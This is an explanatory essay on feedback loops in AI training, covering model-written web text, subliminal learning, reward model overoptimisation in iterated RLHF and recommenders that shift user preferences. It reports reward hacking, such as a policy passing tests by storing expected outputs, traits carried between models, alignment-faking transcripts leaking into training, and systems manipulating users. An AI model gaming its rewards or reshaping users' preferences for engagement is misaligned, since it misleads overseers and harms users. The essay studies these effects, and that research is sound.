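Watermarks would help developers find their own models' text in a crawl. A watermarked model slightly favours tokens that a secret key selects, and anyone with the key can later test a page for an excess of those tokens. This should produce far fewer false alarms than a general detector, but it only works on text from watermarked models, and heavy rewriting or translation can remove the watermark. In the earlier sample of 10,000 pages, models wrote 3,000. If a developer's own models wrote 600 of those, removing them would only lower the model-written share from 30% to 25.5%.

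Recognising its own model's pages in a crawl lets a developer remove them, but it may be more useful for estimating how much of the change in the crawl is self-induced shift and how much comes from rivals. Watermarks can also show that one model learned from another. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) found that a model fine-tuned on watermarked text shows traces of the watermark in its own output. They could detect these traces with high confidence when 5% of the training text was watermarked.

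### What falling loss shows about web text

If model-written text were already ruining pretraining, the loss of new models should have stopped falling, or at least fallen more slowly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's record of these losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) to argue that developers should adopt perplexity as a shared measure of progress. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out data from OpenAI's own code.

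The evaluation organisation METR fitted two straight lines to these figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity itself therefore fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it. At those rates, six months of 2026 brought more progress than the three years before. Two weeks later, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's pretraining loss has also fallen over time.

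Models kept getting better at predicting unseen text as the web filled with chatbot output, and the improvement sped up. This is good evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but it does not show that model-written text is harmless.

OpenAI's code poorly represents the parts of the web most at risk. A company's internal code is fairly uniform, and developers can filter synthetic code effectively before training on it by testing whether it runs. There is no similar test for a page of local history. Newer models may also do better on code because developers train them on more of it. Ivanov tested this objection on other models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*.

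Ivanov measured the perplexity of the base models behind 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, on code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture, all newer than the models' training data. Perplexity on the three mixtures was strongly correlated, so a model that predicts code well usually predicts web text well too. This makes OpenAI's curve more informative than it would be alone. However, correlations were sometimes weaker for single datasets, and a broad web sample can't show what happens to rare content.

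New web text is also a flawed test, because models wrote a good part of it. Language models predict one another's text easily, and the detector Binoculars uses this to recognise such text. A model's loss on new pages could therefore fall partly because the pages have become more like its own output. Loss on OpenAI's test set could fall for the same reason if OpenAI's programmers wrote some of that code with a model's help. Old human text avoids this problem but is likely to be in the training data already.

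There are also doubts about the curve itself. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI admits it has only a little held-out data. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company also changed how it splits text into tokens, which can alter the score per token if the figures do not correct for it. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz considers possible but unlikely.

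By the published measure, GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4 almost three years earlier. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, attributes this flat stretch to OpenAI's failure to scale up its pretraining for about two years. It attributes the sudden drop to OpenAI fixing the problem and applying two years of accumulated research at once. On that account, neither would have much to do with the quality of web text. The comment relies on public remarks and outside estimates. Model collapse is another possible explanation, since the flat stretch began soon after the release of ChatGPT, but it would have trouble explaining why progress resumed while the share of model-written text was still rising.

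Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data reduced the computing power needed for the same result by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. So the newest collections are much better to train on than the old ones, even though they contain more recent web pages.

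That is the net effect of better filtering and any harm from model-written text, and both could be large. Patel and Han also scored the models on ten fairly easy question sets, mostly multiple choice, where scores would hardly change if a model lost a dialect or an obscure fact. To isolate the harm, a researcher would need to train two models of the same size on equal amounts of text, one with the unplanned model-written pages and one with human pages in their place, and then test both on rare topics using text known to be written by people.

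### Traits that pass from one model to the next

Later models can also pick up earlier models' habits, and this needn't affect loss. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model on those numbers. It named the owl as its favourite animal in over 60% of answers, up from 12%, although the training data contained no mention of animals. Harmful tendencies passed through numbers in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

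Filtering by content cannot stop this, because the signal lies in small statistical patterns that a reader wouldn't notice. But the effect largely vanished when the teacher and student models had different starting points. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. If the two models begin with the same settings, a small training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's also moves its settings towards the teacher's, whatever the data. Most new pretraining runs start from fresh random settings, so the risk is probably greater when a developer fine-tunes a model on the output of closely related models than when a developer pretrains a new one on text from the web.

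People write about what chatbots do, publish transcripts and argue about whether AI will turn against them, and models later trained on this text learn from it how an AI is supposed to behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI behaviour. Extra documents about AI systems that act against people's wishes made the models choose such actions more often in test scenarios. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the share of such choices from 45% to 9%. Later training to make the models helpful and safe shrank these differences but did not remove them.

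The researchers controlled each model's training data, so the experiment shows cause and effect. But they added artificial documents in larger proportions than a web crawl would contain, so the experiment does not show how much ordinary web pages matter. The 45% figure measures choices in invented scenarios rather than behavior in everyday use.

One well-documented case began in 2024, when researchers published transcripts of an experiment in which an earlier Claude model believed that Anthropic was retraining it to please a fictional chicken producer called Jones Foods. Anthropic reported in 2025 that early versions of Claude Opus 4 sometimes referred to Jones Foods as if the story were true of them. The earlier model's words had entered the later model's training data and changed its view of its own situation. Anthropic noticed because the name was unusual. A general habit, such as a tendency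 to flatter, would have been much harder to trace.

Self-induced shift accounts for only some of the text about AI in training data. Novels about rebellious robots were there before anyone had deployed a chatbot, but news reports about a chatbot's misconduct and transcripts that users post online exist only because people used the chatbot. This feedback may reinforce good behavior as well as bad. A model known for honesty would lead people to write about honest AI, which might make its successor more honest.

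### Systems that retrieve their own text

A chatbot with web search can retrieve its own text without being retrained. If it answers a question and someone puts the answer on a web page, a later search can find that page. The chatbot's output has then changed the data it receives, as with the navigation app that jams a side road.

What happens next depends on how the system combines its sources. Suppose that a chatbot answers an obscure question by retrieving three pages at random and repeating whatever most of them claim, and that each answer becomes a new page. If a share $p$ of the existing pages is wrong, the chatbot is wrong with a probability of

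$$3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

If 40% of the pages are wrong, a model that compares several of them gives the wrong answer 35% of the time, and the new pages it adds slowly reduce the share that are wrong. If 60% are wrong, it gives the wrong answer 65% of the time, and that share grows. Comparing several sources therefore helps with well-covered subjects, where most pages are right to begin with. On a subject with only a few pages, two early mistakes can be enough to put wrong pages in the majority, and every later answer then looks like further confirmation.

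The example assumes that the search engine treats all pages alike. *Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) tested that assumption in a simulation that repeatedly added language models' answers to a collection of documents, which the same kind of system then searched. The search systems consistently ranked model-written text above human-written text, so human pages gradually lost their place in the results. A wrong model-written answer could push a correct human page out of view. The simulation probably exaggerates the speed of this process, because it added answers directly to the collection, whereas most real answers stay in private conversations.

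This kind of error can spread within hours, but it is easier to undo than one learned in training. Deleting a false page removes it from every later search, while a model trained on the page may keep repeating the error. An operator can also record its chatbot's answers and ignore pages that match them. At the least, the operator should avoid counting several such pages as independent sources. Matching works less well once people have edited the text or a rival's chatbot has rephrased it.

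## Reward models trained on the outputs of earlier policies

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), judges compare answers written by one version of a model, and their choices help train the next version. Developers set up this process on purpose, whereas model-written web pages reach later training sets without any developer planning it.

### One turn of the loop

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, start from the usual three steps: judges compare pairs of a policy's answers, the developer fits a reward model $r$ to their choices, and then trains the policy against it. The formula that turns a lead in score into a probability of being preferred is called the Bradley–Terry model, after two statisticians who published it in 1952. Fitting means looking for the scores that make the judges' actual choices most probable under this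 formula. If a judge chose $y_1$ over $y_2$, the loss for that comparison is

$$-\log P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \log\left(1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}\right).$$

The reward model's loss is 0.31 if it scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change it.

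In the last step, the developer trains the policy $\pi$ to write answers with a high value of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original policy. The second term is a penalty for straying from it. Averaged over the new policy's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the two policies differ. It is zero if they are identical. If the new policy always gives an answer that the original gave one time in a thousand, it is $\log 1000$, or 6.9 units called nats.

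After training, the policy writes answers unlike those the judges compared. The more the developer trains the policy, the less the reward model's training data resemble the answers it scores.

### When length stands in for quality

Suppose judges value an answer of $L$ hundred words at $q(L) = 4L - L^2$ points. More detail helps up to 200 words, and after that the answer becomes tedious. The original policy's answers average 100 words with a standard deviation of 25, so nearly all have between 50 and 150 words. In that range, longer answers are always better. A reward model that fits a straight line to the judges' scores as a function of length adds about 2 points per extra 100 words, and it ranks nearly every pair of these answers correctly.

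Training against this reward model raises the average length by $12.5/\beta$ words and leaves the spread unchanged. The last two columns are for an answer of average length.

| Penalty $\beta$ | Average length | KL divergence | Reward model's score | Value to judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 words | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.25 | 150 words | 2 | 4.0 | 3.75 |
| 0.125 | 200 words | 8 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
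| 0.0625 | 300 words | 32 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.05 | 350 words | 50 | 8.0 | 1.75 |

A developer who saw only the score would choose the weakest penalty and get answers worse than the original ones. When answers average 300 words, the reward model ranks nearly every new pair incorrectly because the shorter answer is now better, although its accuracy on the old comparisons has not changed.

The judges would have valued a 300-word answer at 3 points on the first day too, so only the mix of answers has changed, which makes this covariate shift. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe overoptimisation as covariate shift in a model that cannot match the judges everywhere. They point out that unlimited comparisons from the original policy would not solve the problem. In this example, the straight line that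 best fits answers of 50 to 150 words would still predict the value of 300-word answers poorly.

As with recommender systems, whether the shift counts as concept shift depends on the model's input. If the policy lengthened its answers by repeating itself, a 150-word answer would be worse than before, and a reward model given only the length would face concept shift. But real reward models receive the whole answer, including the repetition. The mortgage default model did not receive the information that loan officers had failed to ask for.

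### Why the errors run one way

A reward model might overrate some answers and underrate others by the same amount. These errors would cancel out across randomly chosen answers. But training favours answers with high scores, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a formula for the simplest case, in which the score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. If an answer scores above average, the expected fraction of that difference due to quality rather than noise is the variance of quality divided by the variance of the score. If quality and noise have equal variance, answers that score 2 points above average are expected to be 1 point above average in quality.

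Noise of this kind makes the gains smaller than they look, but true quality still rises with the score. For quality to fall, the error has to grow as the policy moves away from the training data, as it does in the length example. Gao and colleagues expect this growing error to be the main reason for the falls they measured, and mention trained policies that wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

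When a reward model underrates a type of answer, training makes the policy produce it less often, so it seldom appears in the next set of comparisons. Similarly, a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Collecting new comparisons therefore corrects overrating more reliably than underrating.

### The overoptimisation curves

Measuring true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised against the smaller models using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy generates $n$ answers and the reward model selects the highest-scoring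 one.

With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(a - b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the methods. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. The peak is at $d = a/2b$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

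Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so the gold score took longer to fall. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, but it did not overoptimise more. The KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

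Some later methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods also overoptimise, and that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning fits them well. Smaller models relied more on length. Correcting for length changed the results but did not remove overoptimisation, presumably because length is only one of many features that can stand in for quality.

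Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons $M$. In their theory, each answer's quality is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A share $p$ of all answers suits any given prompt, and $K$ is the largest KL divergence allowed. The average gain is then at most

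$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The limit from $K$ arises because picking the best of $n$ answers produces a KL divergence of roughly $\log n$, and the best of $n$ normal draws lies about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above the average. The other limit arises because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The developer knows nothing about any other suitable answers, so it cannot do better than the best of these.

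In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons and a gold judge of 70 billion parameters, the peak score rose in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. This matched the prediction, although $\log M$ fitted almost as well. The distance a policy can safely move therefore grows only with the logarithm of $M$, so doubling the distance requires squaring the number of comparisons. The theory assumes that the developer chooses all the pairs in advance, but developers can also collect new comparisons from the improved policy.

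### Retraining in rounds

Wolf and colleagues note that collecting new comparisons and refitting the reward model is a case of performative prediction. The reward model is used to train the policy, which then generates the outputs in the reward model's next training data. They add that the retraining theorem does not guarantee convergence to a stable reward model here, because a small change in the reward model can produce a large change in the policy.

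The length example shows how the penalty affects this. In each round, the developer refits the straight line to comparisons of only the latest answers, then trains the original policy again using the refitted line. The table gives the average length after each round.

| Round | $\beta = 0.25$ | $\beta = 0.125$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 words | 200 words | 225 words |
| 2 | 125 words | 100 words | 69 words |
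| 3 | 138 words | 200 words | 264 words |
| 4 | 131 words | 100 words | 20 words |

Each round multiplies the distance from the stable length by $0.125/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With the strongest penalty, the lengths settle at 133 words. With the middle penalty, they alternate forever between 100 and 200 words, because a reward model fitted around 200 words gives no extra reward for length and the policy goes back to 100. With the weakest penalty, the swings grow. A reward model that could fit a curve and had data from several rounds would place the peak at 200 words.

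Gao and colleagues made a more hopeful prediction. If a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, training a new reward model for each, and the constants stay the same, the final score is $b\,d\log k$ higher than it would be with one round. Four rounds could then reach a peak four times as high as one round, because each would gain as much as the first. They expected the rule to fail beyond some number of rounds.

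Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds of reward model training with a 410-million-parameter policy, reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters, and a fixed gold judge of 7 billion. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts. After one round, the gold score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. After four rounds in which the policy was restarted from the original each time, the gold score stayed positive even at large KL divergences, and the gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores had narrowed.

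Fitting the reward model to the comparisons from all rounds worked best. This could be because the pooled data covers more kinds of answer or because there is more of it. A variant that drew on every round but kept the training set the same size as in a single round did only slightly better than using the newest comparisons alone. The amount of data therefore seems to matter more than its variety, at least over four rounds.

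Averaging the reward models from different rounds brought little benefit with the smaller models. With the larger ones, using either the mean or the lowest of the reward models' scores worked almost as well as pooling the data.

Restarting the policy each round was the safest choice. When the policy continued from the previous round, it could not recover from early overoptimisation even with a better reward model, and its average gold score in the third and fourth rounds never rose above zero.

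For most methods the gains faded after three rounds, and every method still showed some overoptimisation. This is evidence against the idea that every round gains as much as the first. It is not a clean test of the formula by Gao and colleagues, though, because distances in their formula add up from round to round, and a policy that restarts does not accumulate distance.

### What a fixed judge rules out

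The gold judge makes these experiments affordable but limits what they can measure. It is a frozen model, so its standards cannot change between rounds. Human judges might come to judge the same answer differently because of fatigue, new guidelines or a policy that changes their opinions, and these experiments cannot capture that shift.

The gold judge also cannot be wrong, because Gao and colleagues define quality as whatever it prefers. They name this as their main limitation, whereas human judges sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. They give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. If a policy learns to write confident falsehoods that judges accept, a reward model with no gap between its scores and the judges' choices will still reward those falsehoods.

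Real judges also disagree, but Gao and colleagues always marked the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. Aouad and colleagues also tried random labels, which reversed about a third of the verdicts, and the gain still grew in a similar way.

### Reusing old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues wanted to update the reward model without paying for new judgements. Their method is importance weighting, which gives an old comparison more weight if the new policy would be more likely to write its two answers. For an original policy $\pi_1$ and a current policy $\pi_i$, the weight is

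$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_2\mid x)}.$$

If each answer is now four times as likely as before, the comparison counts 16 times as much. The full formula also contains the probability that a judge prefers the first answer, but this cancels out because the method assumes it is the same for both policies. The method therefore corrects only for covariate shift. It cannot correct for a change in the judges' standards, because it only reweights verdicts they gave under the old standards.

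Weighting the old comparisons must also fail when they contain nothing like the new answers. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, but as the new answers shift, a finite dataset soon contains few or no similar ones. In the length example, if there are 100,000 old comparisons and the average length has risen to 125 words, the weighted comparisons are as informative as about 13,500 unweighted ones. At 150 words they are equivalent to about 34, and at 200 words to less than one, since only about 6 of the 200,000 old answers are longer than 200 words.

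Ackermann and colleagues shrink such extreme weights by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. This makes training more stable but removes most of the correction. They also refit the reward model only occasionally, and after each refit they measure the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one.

In a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the new method's summaries beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for ordinary training. A separate set of single runs suggests that most of the gain came from moving the reference point of the penalty rather than from the weights. In those runs, ordinary training reached 59.6%, and moving the reference point while keeping the old reward model raised this to 67.5%. Adding one reweighted reward model raised it to 68.6%, and adding a second raised it to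 71.7%.

### How developers refresh reward models

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of the loop at Meta. It covers 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each release, the company collected new conversations, paid annotators to compare answers, refitted the reward models and trained the next version. The table shows how often four successive reward models agreed with annotators on each batch of comparisons from late 2024, where guessing would score 50%.

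| Reward model includes data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each reward model did much worse on the next batch, and adding that batch to its training data restored its accuracy. The models also remained accurate on older batches, which Nie and colleagues attribute to their consistent guidelines for annotators.

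The table does not prove that the changing policy caused the drop. If the policy were the cause, the September model should have done worse every month as the policy moved further away, but it did about as well in December as in October. Differences between batches in prompts, product features or annotators could explain much of the drop. A randomised test gives better evidence that fresh data help. In that test, training on prompts from conversations with the latest version, rather than earlier ones, raised the amount of use among active users by 10.6%.

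Version 12 is a clear case of overoptimisation outside the laboratory. One reward model, trained on data from real users, scored its answers above those of the previous version in 70.7% of comparisons, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. Another, trained on internal conversations, did so in only 43.7%. In a week-long test, use among active users fell by 2.9%. The new version also used many more emojis. Meta now treats a rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two reward models, as a warning. The test measured engagement, so it shows that the first reward model failed to predict what kept people chatting, which may differ from what was good for them.

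More frequent refitting can make each comparison more useful. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated the reward model and a 9-billion-parameter policy after every 64 comparisons. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the system sent the judge the pair on which 100 variants of the reward model disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched a conventional one that used 200,000 comparisons of answers from the original policy. The judge was again a fixed model, so the experiment does not show whether people's judgments would be equally useful for pairs chosen this way.

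Frequent updates can also do harm. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier versions of continuous training collapsed after some number of batches, and they prevented this by adding a small constant to the training signal. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) found that simple continuous updating drove a reward model's accuracy towards chance and produced a worse policy than a frozen reward model did. Updating helped only when the researchers balanced the new data.

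### AI judges and checkable answers

A language model can make new comparisons quickly during training, though this takes some computing time. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses this speed to catch overrated behaviours as they appear. At regular intervals, one language model reads a sample of the policy's latest answers and proposes at most one new penalty, and an AI judge checks later answers for the penalised behaviour. The system drops penalties that the policy no longer triggers, which keeps the list short but could let an old behaviour return. *EvoRS* (2026) similarly revises a whole scoring system, based on a diagnosis of the policy's current answers.

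Like the gold judge in the experiments, an AI judge stays fixed until the developer replaces it. But in a real product its preferences are only a proxy for what people want, so a policy can overoptimise against the judge as well as against the reward model. Ackermann and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4.1 nano in place of the gold model, and the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. GPT-4.1 nano provided both the training labels and the final judgments, so this result could not reveal any flaws in its preferences.

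Updating the judge along with the policy creates another risk. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that the two can settle on shared shortcuts if nothing outside the loop corrects them. *CAFE* (2026) faces this problem because a single model acts as both a search agent and its critic, so every update to one role changes the data for the other. It labels the critic's training pairs by whether the agent completed its task. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses human judgements as the outside check. During training, it uses a set of human comparisons to keep updating the model that scores an AI judge's written critiques.

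Some tasks can be scored without a person or AI judge, because a program can check the answer to a sum or run code against tests. Training on such rewards became a standard part of model development after DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, according to *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026). A correct rule for checking sums stays correct however far the policy moves from its starting point, so it is unaffected by the covariate shift that makes a learned reward model inaccurate. But a policy can still earn reward through errors the rule doesn't check for. If ten tests are meant to show that a program sorts lists, a program that merely stores the ten expected results will pass. More training makes such a shortcut more likely to turn up, and because there is no reward model to refit, someone has to write better tests. Checkable rewards are also of little use for advice, tone or conversation, where developers still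 depend on people or AI judges.

### Time, cost and control

The policy adapts in this loop. Unlike the lenders who sold their loans, it earns nothing from a high score and changes only because the developer trains it. The adaptation can still be strong, because training scores a vast number of answers and reinforces those that score well, so it can find a gap in the reward model that nobody knew about. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

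Developers can find errors quickly. One four-round run by Wolf and colleagues took about 35 hours on a single processor, and Meta needed a week to see that version 12 was worse than the version before it. A flaw that the judges cannot recognise, such as a false claim in a specialised field, may take much longer to find, and more comparisons by the same judges will not speed this up.

The price of new labels depends on who supplies them and how the developer uses them. At an invented price of $1 per human comparison, 10,000 comparisons would cost $10,000. By the rule that Aouad and colleagues found, and ignoring constants, raising the best achievable gain 41% above that baseline would take 100 million comparisons from the original policy, or $100 million. Comparing a new policy's answers is a far cheaper way to make progress. Human labels are also noisy. Meta's reward models matched the label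 about 60% of the time on comparisons labelled by one annotator, and about 71% of the time where three annotators had all agreed.

The developer has more control than any mortgage lender had over the market. It can stop training early, strengthen the penalty, return to an earlier policy and decide which answers the judges see. It can also try a new version on a tenth of its users, as Meta did, before giving it to the rest. These measures don't control the judges' opinions, which may change as they read the policy's answers.

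## Systems rewarded for changing the people who supply their data

When borrowers changed, a mortgage default model's forecasts only got worse. But developers may train a recommender or chatbot for clicks or approval, and then its score goes up if it makes its users easier to please. Whether training produces this behavior depends on the training method as well as the score.

### Incentives that training hides

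Krueger and colleagues say an incentive to change the data is "present" if doing so would improve a system's score. It is "revealed" to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance. The learner "pursues" the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

Suppose a news site's sports fans click predictably and its other readers do not. A recommender scored on predicting clicks would do better if the other readers left, so it has an incentive to drive them away. Training based only on the next click hides this incentive from the recommender. Even a recommender that could discover the incentive might not act on it, because driving readers away may be hard to learn or may improve its score less than making better predictions.

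Krueger and colleagues built two small tests to find out which methods reveal such incentives. In one, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But whenever it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be zero at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an expected squared error of 2. Always predicting 0.6 for the second number and zero for the first lowers this to 1.36, because the learner's own predictions keep the first number at zero.

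Ordinary gradient descent passes the test. It adjusts each prediction to reduce the error at the current step. The benefit of a high second prediction comes one step later, so gradient descent does not push that prediction up.

The result can change when an outer loop selects among learners. Population-based training, a method for tuning settings such as the learning rate, runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner whose second prediction happens to be above 0.5 has a lower error, so the method copies it. Large populations trained this way often failed, even though error was measured the same way as before.

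The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a point. The learner is trained only on the current reward, so it should always defect. Learners nearly always defected without an outer loop of selection, but large populations under frequent selection often learned to cooperate.

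Selection had this effect even when it was based on a single round's reward. Learners that cooperate in one round have usually cooperated in the round before, so their current reward includes the extra point. The same correlation can bias a method with no outer loop. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards that came with it, settled on cooperation in 10 of 30 runs. Krueger and colleagues had to choose favourable starting conditions to get this result, and without them Q-learning always defected.

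The outer loop can be a choice people make rather than an algorithm. A company might run several versions of a recommender on separate groups of users for a month and keep the version with the most clicks. This selects for whatever raised the clicks, including changes in the users, even if the company trained every version only on immediate clicks.

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through copies of the environment. A learner that makes the next step easier then passes the benefit to whichever learner takes its place, so selection no longer favours the first learner. This reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection at every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The company could do the equivalent by continually moving users between versions.

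The remedy did not work on a simulated news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Putting an article at the top of the page always increases the reader's interest in its topic, and readers who like what they see come back more often. Some shift is therefore certain, so the experiment tests whether selection adds to it. With 20 recommenders and selection for accuracy every ten steps, accuracy rose faster, but the readership and its interests also changed faster, and interests changed more in total. Among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, those trained with selection caused more shift than equally accurate ones trained without it.

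Context swapping hardly affected the rate or extent of this shift. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the copies of the site diverge, so a recommender moved to another copy serves readers who need different recommendations. If so, context swapping may fail where a platform most needs it, because groups of users will diverge whenever different versions change them.

### Recommenders trained to look ahead

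In those tests, the systems were rewarded for later effects by accident. Some platforms now train for later effects deliberately, using reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a long series of interactions. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared this approach with training that maximises only the immediate response.

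The users are simulated. Each user's preference is a direction on a circle, and the user gets more from an item the closer its direction is to that preference. All users' preferences start near 130 degrees. Users whose preferences lie in either of two other regions of the circle choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. Users also tend to adopt preferences they expect the recommender to satisfy.

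The table shows the value of each system's recommendations under three sets of preferences: those users held at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed with a recommender that picks items at random.

| Preferences used to value the items | Short-sighted | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Held at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
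| Developed with random items | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one by shifting nearly all users' preferences to one region. The content it showed them had no value according to their original preferences. The short-sighted system shifted preferences in the same direction, though less far, even though its training didn't reward later engagement. Removing the incentive to change people therefore doesn't prevent all change.

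For the last column, Carroll and colleagues added two terms to the quantity that training maximises:

$$r(x_t,u_t) + \nu_1\, r(x_t,u_0) + \nu_2\, r(x_t,\tilde u_t).$$

Here $r(x,u)$ is the value of item $x$ to someone with preferences $u$. The user's current preferences are $u_t$, their starting preferences are $u_0$, and $\tilde u_t$ are the preferences that random recommendations would have produced. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set the strength of the penalty, which lowers the reward for a recommendation that only the changed user would value.

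As a result, engagement fell by about 30% compared with the unpenalised long-horizon system. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but few companies would accept it voluntarily.

A real platform cannot observe preferences directly, and it should not have to release a harmful recommender to learn its effects. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a model on 7,500 simulated histories of what users saw and chose, and used it to predict how preferences would change under a new recommender. The model ranked the systems correctly but overrated the worst one, a long-horizon system trained without the penalty. It estimated the total of the three measures for that system at 7.2, when the true total was 3.4. The method also requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, although a moderately wrong assumption did little harm to the results in their tests.

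The simulation shows that long-horizon training can teach a system to change people when its environment allows it. Carroll and colleagues built that opportunity into the environment, so the result doesn't show how often it exists elsewhere.

### Can a preference change be safe?

The penalty uses "safe shifts", changes in preference that the designer trusts, as its standard of comparison. The simplest choice is no change. Carroll and colleagues call this very crude, since people's tastes change for good reasons, and this standard would penalise a listener's new interest in opera.

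Their other choice is the change that would occur "naturally", ideally the way someone's preferences would develop if they could see everything on offer and choose freely. Nobody can observe that, so a random recommender serves as a substitute.

One objection is that no such baseline is neutral. If 90% of a site's catalogue is pop music, a random feed is mostly pop too, and the listener's "natural" shift is towards pop. Producers also fill a catalogue with whatever the platform's ranking has rewarded, so past recommendations shape even a random feed. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, random recommendations also moved users, in the opposite direction from the other systems. Starting preferences are not neutral either. On X, for example, people's feeds already reflected accounts the algorithm had led them to follow.

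The objection is correct, but it weakens some uses of a baseline more than others. A baseline can still serve as an alarm. A shift that looks bad from several starting points deserves investigation even if none of them is neutral, and the long-horizon system did badly by both standards in the table. Using the baseline as a training target is harder to defend, because this trains the system to keep people near preferences they never chose.

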